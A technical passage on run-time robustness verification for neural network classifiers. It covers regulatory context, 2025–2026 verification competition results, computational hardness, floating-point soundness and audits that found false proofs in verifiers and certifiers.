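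The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples and tampered training data. Lorenz and colleagues wrote that European guidelines and legislation had adopted the combination of network, verifier and fallback. The Act's wording is looser, because it leaves the choice of technical solution to the developer. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the oversight rules apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

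In a non-binding guide to robustness, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness is compromised, and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. A run-time check could supply that alert. AESIA also recommends testing a system on hardware that matches the final installation. This is especially important for a verifier with a deadline, because its result can depend on the machine's speed.

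The guide recommends more extensive tests because a proof of local robustness covers only the sample tested. A run-time check would address the same problem by testing the input in use. In December 2025, the technical standards meant to detail the Act's robustness requirements were still in draft, as were those for human oversight (see the companion guide, AESIA 2025).

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. For a run-time check, a sudden surge in flagged inputs is one abnormal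 condition.

A system will not always be able to ask a person about a flagged input. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers advanced automation in which the human may be working remotely or absent. Such a system would need an automatic fallback. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

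Run-time monitoring in this field usually means checking whether operating conditions, such as altitude, lighting and weather, match those the network was trained for. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, describe monitors of this kind. Such a monitor can detect fog that was absent from the training data, even if the network's answer is stable and would pass a robustness check. It would not detect a small adversarial change to an image taken on a clear day. Monitors and robustness checks therefore catch different problems, and a system could use both.

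### Use in practice

There appears to be no public account of a deployed classifier that withholds its answer when a verifier finds no proof, although a company could be using one privately. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research projects on certification remained at "low levels of technology readiness". They called for shared, carefully checked software and for comparisons of how much computation each method needs, to help users choose.

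The closest example comes from control engineering. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a run-time verifier for neural networks that help keep a moving system within safe limits. The verifier checks a limited stretch of the system's possible future at a time, because verifying all of its behaviour in advance may be infeasible. In a demonstration with a satellite approaching another spacecraft, the verifier detected violations and added little computation. This is little evidence of how a classifier's users would cope with withheld answers.

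## How large a network a verifier can check, and how fast

A run-time check is useful only if it finishes while someone is still waiting for the answer. In 2020, Liu and colleagues measured 11 seconds per exact call on a network of only about 100 neurons. At that speed, finding the radius of one digit took about a minute and a half. An incomplete call took less than a second. Verifiers are now far faster, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that any exact verifier can be fast on every network.

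### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Here a proposed solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

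The proof of hardness shows that a verifier could solve logical puzzles such as 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make every clause in a formula true. A typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the annual verification competition with 100 networks, each encoding a random 3-SAT formula. Each network has one input per variable, one hidden ReLU per clause and two more hidden ReLUs per variable.

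An encoding of that size can work as follows. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The clause above becomes

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃),

which equals 1 for the single assignment that makes the clause false and 0 for the other seven. To rule out values between true and false, the network adds a term for each variable,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If the margin is the sum of all these terms, it is never negative, and it reaches zero only at an assignment that makes every clause true. The inputs fill the ℓ∞ region of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. Proving that the margin is positive throughout this region therefore means proving that no assignment satisfies the formula.

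Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases to consider. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about one second for 30 unstable ReLUs and about 37 years for 60.

But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and branch and bound usually discards most combinations in large groups. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 of the 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 variables. Katz and colleagues' 186 queries about collision-avoidance networks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them.

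### Results on images in 2026

The organisers of the 2026 competition ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Most teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Whoever proposed a benchmark (a set of related queries) also set its time limits. A tool gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got none for speed.

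On the main track of 3,373 queries, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, Vibecheck 3,108, PyRAT about 2,700 and NeuralSAT about 2,600. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. These totals are a poor guide to performance on images, because almost a third of the queries concern very small sentence classifiers. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the main image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
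| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, networks trained for certification | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, fully connected networks | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
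| MNIST, slanted digits | 300 s | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 210 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detection, small YOLO network | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes. The networks are residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, with 17 to 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN found most counterexamples in about a second. It proved the easier images robust in two to four seconds, but most of its other proofs took 17 to 30 seconds. On TinyImageNet, many proofs took 20 to 40 seconds and some took about a minute.

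VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, is by far the largest network in the table. Its 18 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each, while the other three took 17 to 19 minutes.

The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 queries, taking from just over a second to more than a minute each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in about a second each, but some of those proofs may be false. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark would seldom expose a false proof because it leaves out nearly all images with known counterexamples.

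No tool proved any traffic sign robust on the binarized networks, which restrict weights or internal values to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found most of its 36 counterexamples in less than six seconds each, but two took more than four minutes. Most proofs for the object detector took about 2.2 seconds. Each proof shows that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object.

### Progress since 2025

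The previous year's results appear in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won that competition too, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The clearest progress was on the CIFAR-100 networks:

| Tool | CIFAR-100 queries solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
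| NeuralSAT | 112 of 200 | 137 of 200 |
| PyRAT | 86 of 200 | 119 of 200 |

The test images may differ between years, but a gain of 31 queries for α,β-CROWN is larger than chance would normally produce. Some of PyRAT's gain may come from hardware, because its team moved from a machine without a graphics card to one that had one. On several benchmarks with small networks, the best tools had already solved every query in 2025, so they could not improve.

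The table omits NNV, which reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100 in 2025. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200 queries, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs conflict with a counterexample. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV reported 93 proofs in 2026.

### What the scores mean for a live classifier

A verifier would settle a higher percentage of ordinary inputs than of the competition's images, and take less time on average, because the benchmark organisers removed many easy images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain linear bounds could certify and kept some with known counterexamples. For the vision transformers, they removed nearly every image that was easy to decide either way.

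The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with linear bounds, which makes a network easier to verify, and the transformers were trained on adversarial images. Results for an ordinary network of the same size will probably be worse.

The time limits are also generous. A network classifies an image in a few milliseconds, so even a one-second verification makes the answer hundreds of times slower. At 19 seconds per image, a system that receives 10,000 images an hour would need about 53 graphics cards in parallel. A person who reads an image in five seconds would be faster, though probably more expensive.

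The published times are not the shortest possible, however. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs on the smaller CIFAR-100 network took almost exactly 19 seconds, which suggests that every harder query goes through the same fixed series of steps. PyRAT proved some of the same queries in less than five seconds. Teams had no reason to shorten these steps, because the competition did not reward speed. It also made allowance for start-up time, which was 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. A deployed check would avoid most of that delay by keeping the verifier loaded.

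### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every query on VGG16 but left 77 unsolved on the vision transformers, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters.

| Network | Parameters | Input values that can change | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
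| Two-level lattice | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of input values that can change often matters more than the size of the network. The lattice networks, an artificial design with only two inputs, show that a verifier can handle tens of millions of parameters when few inputs vary. The VGG16 queries all use the same network, so its size cannot explain why three of them took about a hundred times as long as the fastest. The slow ones are probably those that allow the most pixels to change.

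A larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable, which makes proofs harder, but it also makes counterexamples more common and easier to find. The slowest queries therefore tend to have an ε close to the true radius. The small two-ReLU network, for example, needed a split only when ε was just below its radius. On the indoor-object benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. Such small changes help explain why α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

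Architecture matters because verifiers handle some operations better than others. A verifier can represent a ReLU exactly after one split, but attention in a transformer multiplies computed values together and applies the softmax function, and no single split makes either operation exact. The vision transformers also use a simpler component in place of the standard layer normalization.

One network can be harder to verify than another even if both compute the same function. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make more of its ReLUs unstable without changing its answers. The competition included 120 queries made from original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, PyRAT solved 94, and SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal tool, solved 52.

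To see the effects of training and width, it helps to look at results without any filtering. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark of networks trained for certification, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Data and ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
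| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 2/255, the wide network was more accurate than the standard one but had a lower verified score and more than twice as many timeouts. The lower score doesn't show that the wide network is less robust, because if every image that timed out were robust and correctly classified, it would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%. A run-time check would have to flag those images either way. The timeouts on the wide network alone used more than 16 days of computing time.

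The networks for 8/255 had fewer timeouts even though ε was four times as large. Kaulen trained each network for its own ε, and training for a large ε generally keeps the verifier's bounds tighter. That training also lowered accuracy from about 84% to 57%. These rows therefore cannot separate the effect of ε from the effect of training. The traffic-sign networks of Lorenz and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, because at the same ε, training for certification cut the share of flagged signs by about two thirds.

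### Making the check cheaper

An obvious saving is to try a fast method first and call the slow one only if it fails, as in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. Suppose linear bounds take 10 milliseconds and certify 90% of inputs, and branch and bound takes 20 seconds on the rest. The average time is

0.01 + 0.1 × 20 ≈ 2 seconds,

a tenth of the time that the slow method would need if it ran on everything. But one input in ten still takes 20 seconds, which doesn't help a car that needs an answer at once. An attacker could also send only difficult inputs, and the average would rise to 20 seconds.

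SuperSimple, which uses simple methods, found 1,007 counterexamples on the main track without a graphics card, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. It found only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982, partly because some benchmarks leave out the easy ones. On a malware-classification benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 queries. It might therefore be enough for an app store like the one Lorenz and colleagues describe, if the benchmark's definition of a small change suits the attacks the store expects.

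A verifier can also save time by handling several inputs together. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* groups inputs on which the network computes in similar ways and tries to certify every input in the group as robust with a single proof. If the proof fails, the verifier must try smaller groups or single inputs. In live use, the system must wait until enough similar inputs have arrived, and one attacked input is enough to make the joint proof fail. Batching therefore suits a queue of app submissions better than a stream of road signs.

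Running many separate proofs side by side on one graphics card is simpler. It increases the number of inputs checked per hour but does not shorten the wait for any one of them. The competition measures one query at a time, and Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future years.

A verifier can also reuse earlier proofs. The one in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* stores combinations of ReLU cases that it has already ruled out. A combination that is impossible in one region is also impossible in any region inside it, so the stored combinations help when a search for the radius tests a smaller ε around the same input. They help much less with a new input, because the region around it seldom lies inside an old one.

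An old certificate can sometimes cover a new input completely. If the verifier has certified an input x at radius r, and a new input x′ satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r − ε,

then every point within ε of x′ is within r of x. The system can release the answer for x′ after computing one distance. For the linear classifier, the input (4, 2) has an ℓ2 radius of 2, so at ε = 0.5 its certificate covers every new input within 1.5.

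A new image rarely falls within the certified radius of a stored one. On the convolutional MNIST network of Liu and colleagues, correctly classified digits had an average certified radius of 0.0175. With ε = 0.010, a new image would have to match a stored one to within about two brightness steps at every pixel. A fixed camera watching an unchanging scene might produce images this similar, but handwritten digits from different people will not be.

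### Monitors that do not examine the neighbourhood

Some monitors avoid the computation a proof requires by not analysing the region around the input. Gupta and Henzinger's monitor compares each new input with similar past ones, so the computation it needs depends on how many past inputs it stores and how efficiently it can search them, not on the network's architecture. It can therefore monitor a network far too large for any verifier.

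This monitor's alarms are conclusive but its passes are not, the reverse of an incomplete verifier. An alarm means that the system has given different classes to two inputs within ε of each other. An attacker who alters a photograph that the system has never seen will usually cause no alarm.

Another kind of monitor uses the network's internal values. After training, an engineer records the range of each neuron's output over the training examples of each class. At run time, the monitor checks whether each neuron's output for the new input falls within its range for the predicted class, which takes two comparisons per neuron.

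The small two-ReLU network shows how this differs from a robustness check. Suppose that on training examples of class A, h₁ ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 and h₂ from 0 to 1.2.

| Input | h₁ and h₂ | Range monitor | ℓ∞ robustness radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | pass | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.05) | 1.05 and 0.95 | pass | 0.05 |
| (3, 2) | 5 and 1 | flag | 2 |

The monitor passes the second input although it lies almost on the decision boundary, and flags the third although it lies far from the boundary. It detects unfamiliar inputs, which can be useful when a camera photographs an object that belongs to none of the classes, but it doesn't check whether a small change to the input would change the answer. A pass therefore doesn't rule out even a very small attack, and an attacker who knows the monitor's ranges can look for an adversarial example that stays inside them.

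### How far verification has reached for language models

A sentence, unlike an image, has no obvious small region around it to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that checking every text up to a given length is infeasible for a verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length, and in the worst case the verifier has to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of texts whose structure lets a program analyse them as a whole, such as all texts that follow a simple grammar.

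The same paper argues against relying on a global Lipschitz limit for language models. Such a limit applies to distances between the lists of numbers that represent words, not to differences between texts. It also forces attention to spread over many words, but many tasks require the model to pick out one.

In the competition's sentence benchmark, verifiers check only a small part of the system, a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden ReLUs. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers for the classifier. One version of the classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another recognises medical questions. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. Verifiers must prove that the whole box receives the right class. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026,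 with a limit of 20 seconds per query, it proved 418 and refuted 662.

A proof here covers every point in the box, but a rewording with the same meaning may fall outside it. A counterexample may also be a point that no sentence produces. The verifier does not check the language model that turns the sentence into numbers. The designers suggest using such small verified classifiers to screen inputs to larger systems.

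Work on the models themselves has so far covered individual components. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Verification took about one second per sample for the first layer. The test used only five samples, with 480 queries across 12 attention heads and eight positions per sample. The certificates cover attention within a layer, not the word the model finally produces. Linear bounds beat interval bounds on small models but did worse on GPT-2, so a method's results on small networks were a poor guide to its performance on this one.

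*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich that was also entered in the competition, to language models. CORA encloses the possible values at each layer in a zonotope, a many-sided shape with a compact description. The paper defines the task over a continuous region of input numbers, so one must still work out how such a proof applies to actual changes in wording.

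None of these results provides a run-time check on a large language model's answers. Current models can be more than a thousand times as large as GPT-2, and they produce long texts one token at a time, each depending on those before it. Checking a whole answer would require a much faster verifier and a definition of which prompts count as close and which answers count as the same.

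## Whether the proof holds for the software that runs

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function, but a deployed classifier is a program running on a particular machine. The program's output can differ from the function's because computers round numbers. The verifier is also a program, and a bug in it can produce a false proof. Audits of verifiers have found both problems.

### Sums that depend on their order

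Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Double precision uses 64 bits per number and keeps about 16 decimal digits. Just above 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶. As a result,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

The number format can change the result of a calculation. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic and in double precision, but 0 in single precision, a 32-bit format that many networks use.

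Each neuron in a network adds up many products, often hundreds. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. A graphics card splits long sums among units that work in parallel and may combine their results in a different order each time. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores for the same input.

Such differences can change the class only very near the decision boundary. For example, the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −10 has an exact score of 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000005, on the input (2, 1 + 2⁻²³), whose second value is the next single-precision number above 1. If a computer working in single precision adds the two products first, it rounds their sum to 10 and gets a final score of 0. If it subtracts 10 from the second product before adding the first, no rounding occurs and the score is positive.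 A program that assigns zero to the other class would therefore classify this input differently depending on the order of addition.

A run-time check would flag this input anyway at any practical ε. But a certificate covers a whole region, and the edge of that region may come within a rounding error of the decision boundary. The proof can then be correct in exact arithmetic while the deployed network assigns a different class to some input in the region.

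### What a verifier would have to model

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed with exact real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed network can produce. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but only to keep their bounds valid for the exact network. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't make it practically sound either, unless the deployed network also computes exactly.

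Their proof needs only a neuron that adds constants. Interval arithmetic guards against rounding by rounding the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. Applied to the sum above, it gives different ranges for the two orders:

| Order the verifier uses | Range it computes | Deployed results covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ | 0 to 2 | 0 and 1 |
| (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 | 1 to 1 | only 1 |

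Both ranges contain the exact answer, so the verifier is theoretically sound with either order. But the range from the second order excludes the 0 that a deployed network could compute. Szász and colleagues prove that such failures exist under any fixed rounding rule if the deployed system may add in any order. Linear bounds have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic.

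A practically sound verifier would have to model the number format, the rounding rule and the order of operations on the deployed machine. Interval bounds computed in that order are valid if it never changes, but if it varies, the verifier has to cover the lowest and highest results any order can give. Sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these extremes is NP-hard. They tested well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier missed the difference in at least some of them.

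They do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Such assumptions are easier to justify for a run-time check than for an offline evaluation, because the operator knows which machine runs the classifier and may be able to fix its settings. The operator would still need a verifier that takes those settings into account. Alternatively, the operator could run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and can put a known limit on rounding errors.

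### Counterexamples that hold on only one machine

In 2025, the organisers of the annual verification competition found that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one kind of hardware but not on another (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no numerical tolerance and once with a small one. The two rankings were the same except that fifth and sixth place swapped.

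That episode probably prompted the stricter rule for 2026, although Ladner and colleagues give only a general reason for it. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by up to a fixed tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose the smallest margin in a region is 0.00005. A tool that proves the margin positive is right, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit the point with that margin as a counterexample.

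Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted region. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof was wrong. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still receives full points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that reported a proof.

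Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds. The rule makes borderline decisions reproducible, but they still depend on the software that the organisers chose.

A run-time check could use a similar safety margin by requiring the verifier's lower bound to exceed a small positive number instead of zero. The check would then withhold a few more answers. The margin protects the guarantee only if someone has proved that the network's rounding errors cannot exceed it.

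### Planting counterexamples to catch false proofs

Mistakes in a verifier's code can cause much larger errors than rounding. The competition detects a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample to the same query, so it misses false proofs on hard queries where no tool finds one. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query on a set of vision transformers. No other tool refuted any of them, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

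In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by building networks with counterexamples whose locations they knew. The hard part was hiding the counterexamples from the attacks that many verifiers run before attempting a proof.

For each network, the researchers generated 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of these inputs, they chose a nearby point to become the counterexample. They changed every input value by 98% to 100% of ε, which puts the point close to a corner of the region. Then they trained the network towards two conflicting goals, misclassifying the chosen points and resisting attacks everywhere else.

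Two adjustments made this work. The training stopped increasing the wrong class's lead at a chosen point once it reached 0.01, because attacks easily find points that the network misclassifies by a wide margin. The training also reused attacks from the last 300 rounds, because a network trained against only the newest attack tended to become vulnerable to older ones again. In a comparison on four network settings, training against only the newest attack produced no hidden counterexamples.

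Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with PGD (5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts) and with AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks. They kept only the planted counterexamples in regions where these attacks found no counterexamples, which left 206 across 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, which helps explain why the attacks missed them.

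Any proof of robustness for one of these 206 regions is false. The table counts the false proofs in the groups of networks where they occurred.

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
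| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh activation | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs. But neither could handle the vision transformers, and neither proved anything on the average-pooling or tanh networks, even for inputs without a planted counterexample. Because they gave no proofs on those networks, the absence of false ones there is weak evidence that they are sound.

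The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a software library that the two verifiers used to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library's code treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width, so it returned wrong bounds, without any warning, when the window moved by a different distance. The library's developers fixed the mistake after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, although its developers again suspected the connection to an external solver.

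These two verifiers share a library, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. An operator who runs a second verifier as a safeguard should choose one that computes its bounds with different code. SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA, so it would not be an independent check on α,β-CROWN.

The 2026 competition included 60 queries inspired by this work, some with hidden counterexamples. It also included 100 networks that encode logical formulas. These serve the same purpose, because their designer knew beforehand that half of the formulas had a solution and half did not.

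### Defects in a Lipschitz certifier

The check for Lipschitz networks is far simpler than branch and bound because it only compares each margin with a stored constant multiplied by ε. Even so, Tobler and colleagues found three defects in the program that Leino and colleagues had released for their globally robust networks. One mistake could make the stored constants too small, as could rounding in the program's arithmetic. Another mistake could cause the final comparison to certify an input exactly on the decision boundary.

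Tobler and colleagues showed how serious the first mistake could be by deliberately altering an MNIST network that had no special training for robustness. The network's accuracy was 98.45%. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, the program reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42%, so it certified nearly every correct answer. But they found counterexamples for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. A run-time check based on this program would have given almost no protection.

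On networks with ordinary robust training, the old program's results were close to those of a sound replacement. The main danger is therefore that an untrusted supplier could advertise robustness that its network does not have. Tobler and colleagues reported the two coding mistakes to the developers.

They also found a weakness in the method itself. The constants depend on the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The program estimated this factor using power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector and measures the stretch. The estimate approaches the true factor from below, so it is usually slightly too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

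Gram iteration approaches the factor from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, repeats this n times, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries. That number can't be smaller than the final matrix's stretching factor, so its 2ⁿ-th root can't be smaller than the original one. For a matrix that doubles one input value and leaves another unchanged, the true factor is 2, and the two methods give:

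| Rounds | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

Both methods are accurate after a few rounds, but only Gram iteration gives a number that is safe to use whenever it stops.

### A replacement with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets a written specification. Under their specification, if the certifier passes an output at a given ε, every input within ε of the one that produced that output must receive the same class. The tool confirmed that the code meets this specification. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding error.

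The verifier computes the constants for a network once, with Gram iteration, and then uses each output's scores to check it. On a 2021 laptop, each check took about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing text, whatever the size of the network.

The table shows the results on three sets of test images. Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

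| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε (ℓ2) | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Time to compute the constants | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Outputs certified | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Certified and correct | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Errors among all answers | 1.6% | 10.9% | 42.3% |
| Errors among certified answers | 0.4% | 4.9% | 22% |

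When nobody attacked the system, certified answers were wrong much less often than answers in general on all three image sets. On CIFAR-10, however, the check would withhold more than half of the answers, and more than a fifth of those it released would still be wrong.

The new certifier certifies nearly as many outputs as any sound verifier could. On MNIST, it certified 95.74% of outputs, and attacks showed that no sound verifier could certify more than about 97.5%. The old program certified 95.76%.

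The 19 hours are needed once for each trained network, and again after every retraining. The certifier handles only dense networks with ReLU activations, in which every neuron in a layer receives every output of the layer before. It can't yet certify convolutional networks, which are much more accurate on photographs. The layers also can't have biases, the constants that most networks add to each weighted sum, although Tobler and colleagues expect this to be easy to change.

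The proof assumes some standard facts about norms and relies on Dafny's tools working correctly. It also models the network with exact real numbers, so the guarantee does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

### Allowing for rounding in the network

Murray (2026), one of the three researchers, took up that last gap in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray first asked whether rounding could make the Dafny certifier's answers false in practice. A Lipschitz check understates the true radius of most inputs, and that margin might have been enough to offset the rounding errors.

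Murray found false certificates for all three networks, but only at budgets between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in single precision. At the budgets in the table above, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample to any certified test image. Murray also altered the weights of networks to enlarge their rounding errors. This lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of their certified test images had counterexamples at the usual budgets. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not examine rounding in the network.

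A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the constant K of the exact network and subtracts separate allowances for rounding. An answer passes if, for every rival class,

computed margin − εK − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the input received, and E₂ limits it at any input within ε. Both are necessary because the computed margin may be too high at the first input and too low at the second. In the earlier example with a margin of 1.5, a constant of 3 and ε = 0.4, the old check leaves 0.3 to spare. The new check passes the answer if the two allowances add up to less than 0.3.

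Murray's bounds on rounding error hold for any order of addition. This makes them looser, but it avoids the search for the worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. The method assumes that each operation rounds in the standard way, and it checks that no number grows too large for the format.

How loose the error limit is depends heavily on the number format. For a sum of 784 products, the limit is about 0.005% of the products' combined size in single precision but about 47% in half precision (16 bits), so certification at half precision is not feasible with this method.

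Allowing for rounding in single precision reduced verified robust accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Murray recovered most of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 by comparing the network's values with those from a double-precision run, a step designed for certification before deployment. The new certifier takes milliseconds per input. It computes the constants in double precision while tracking the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions.

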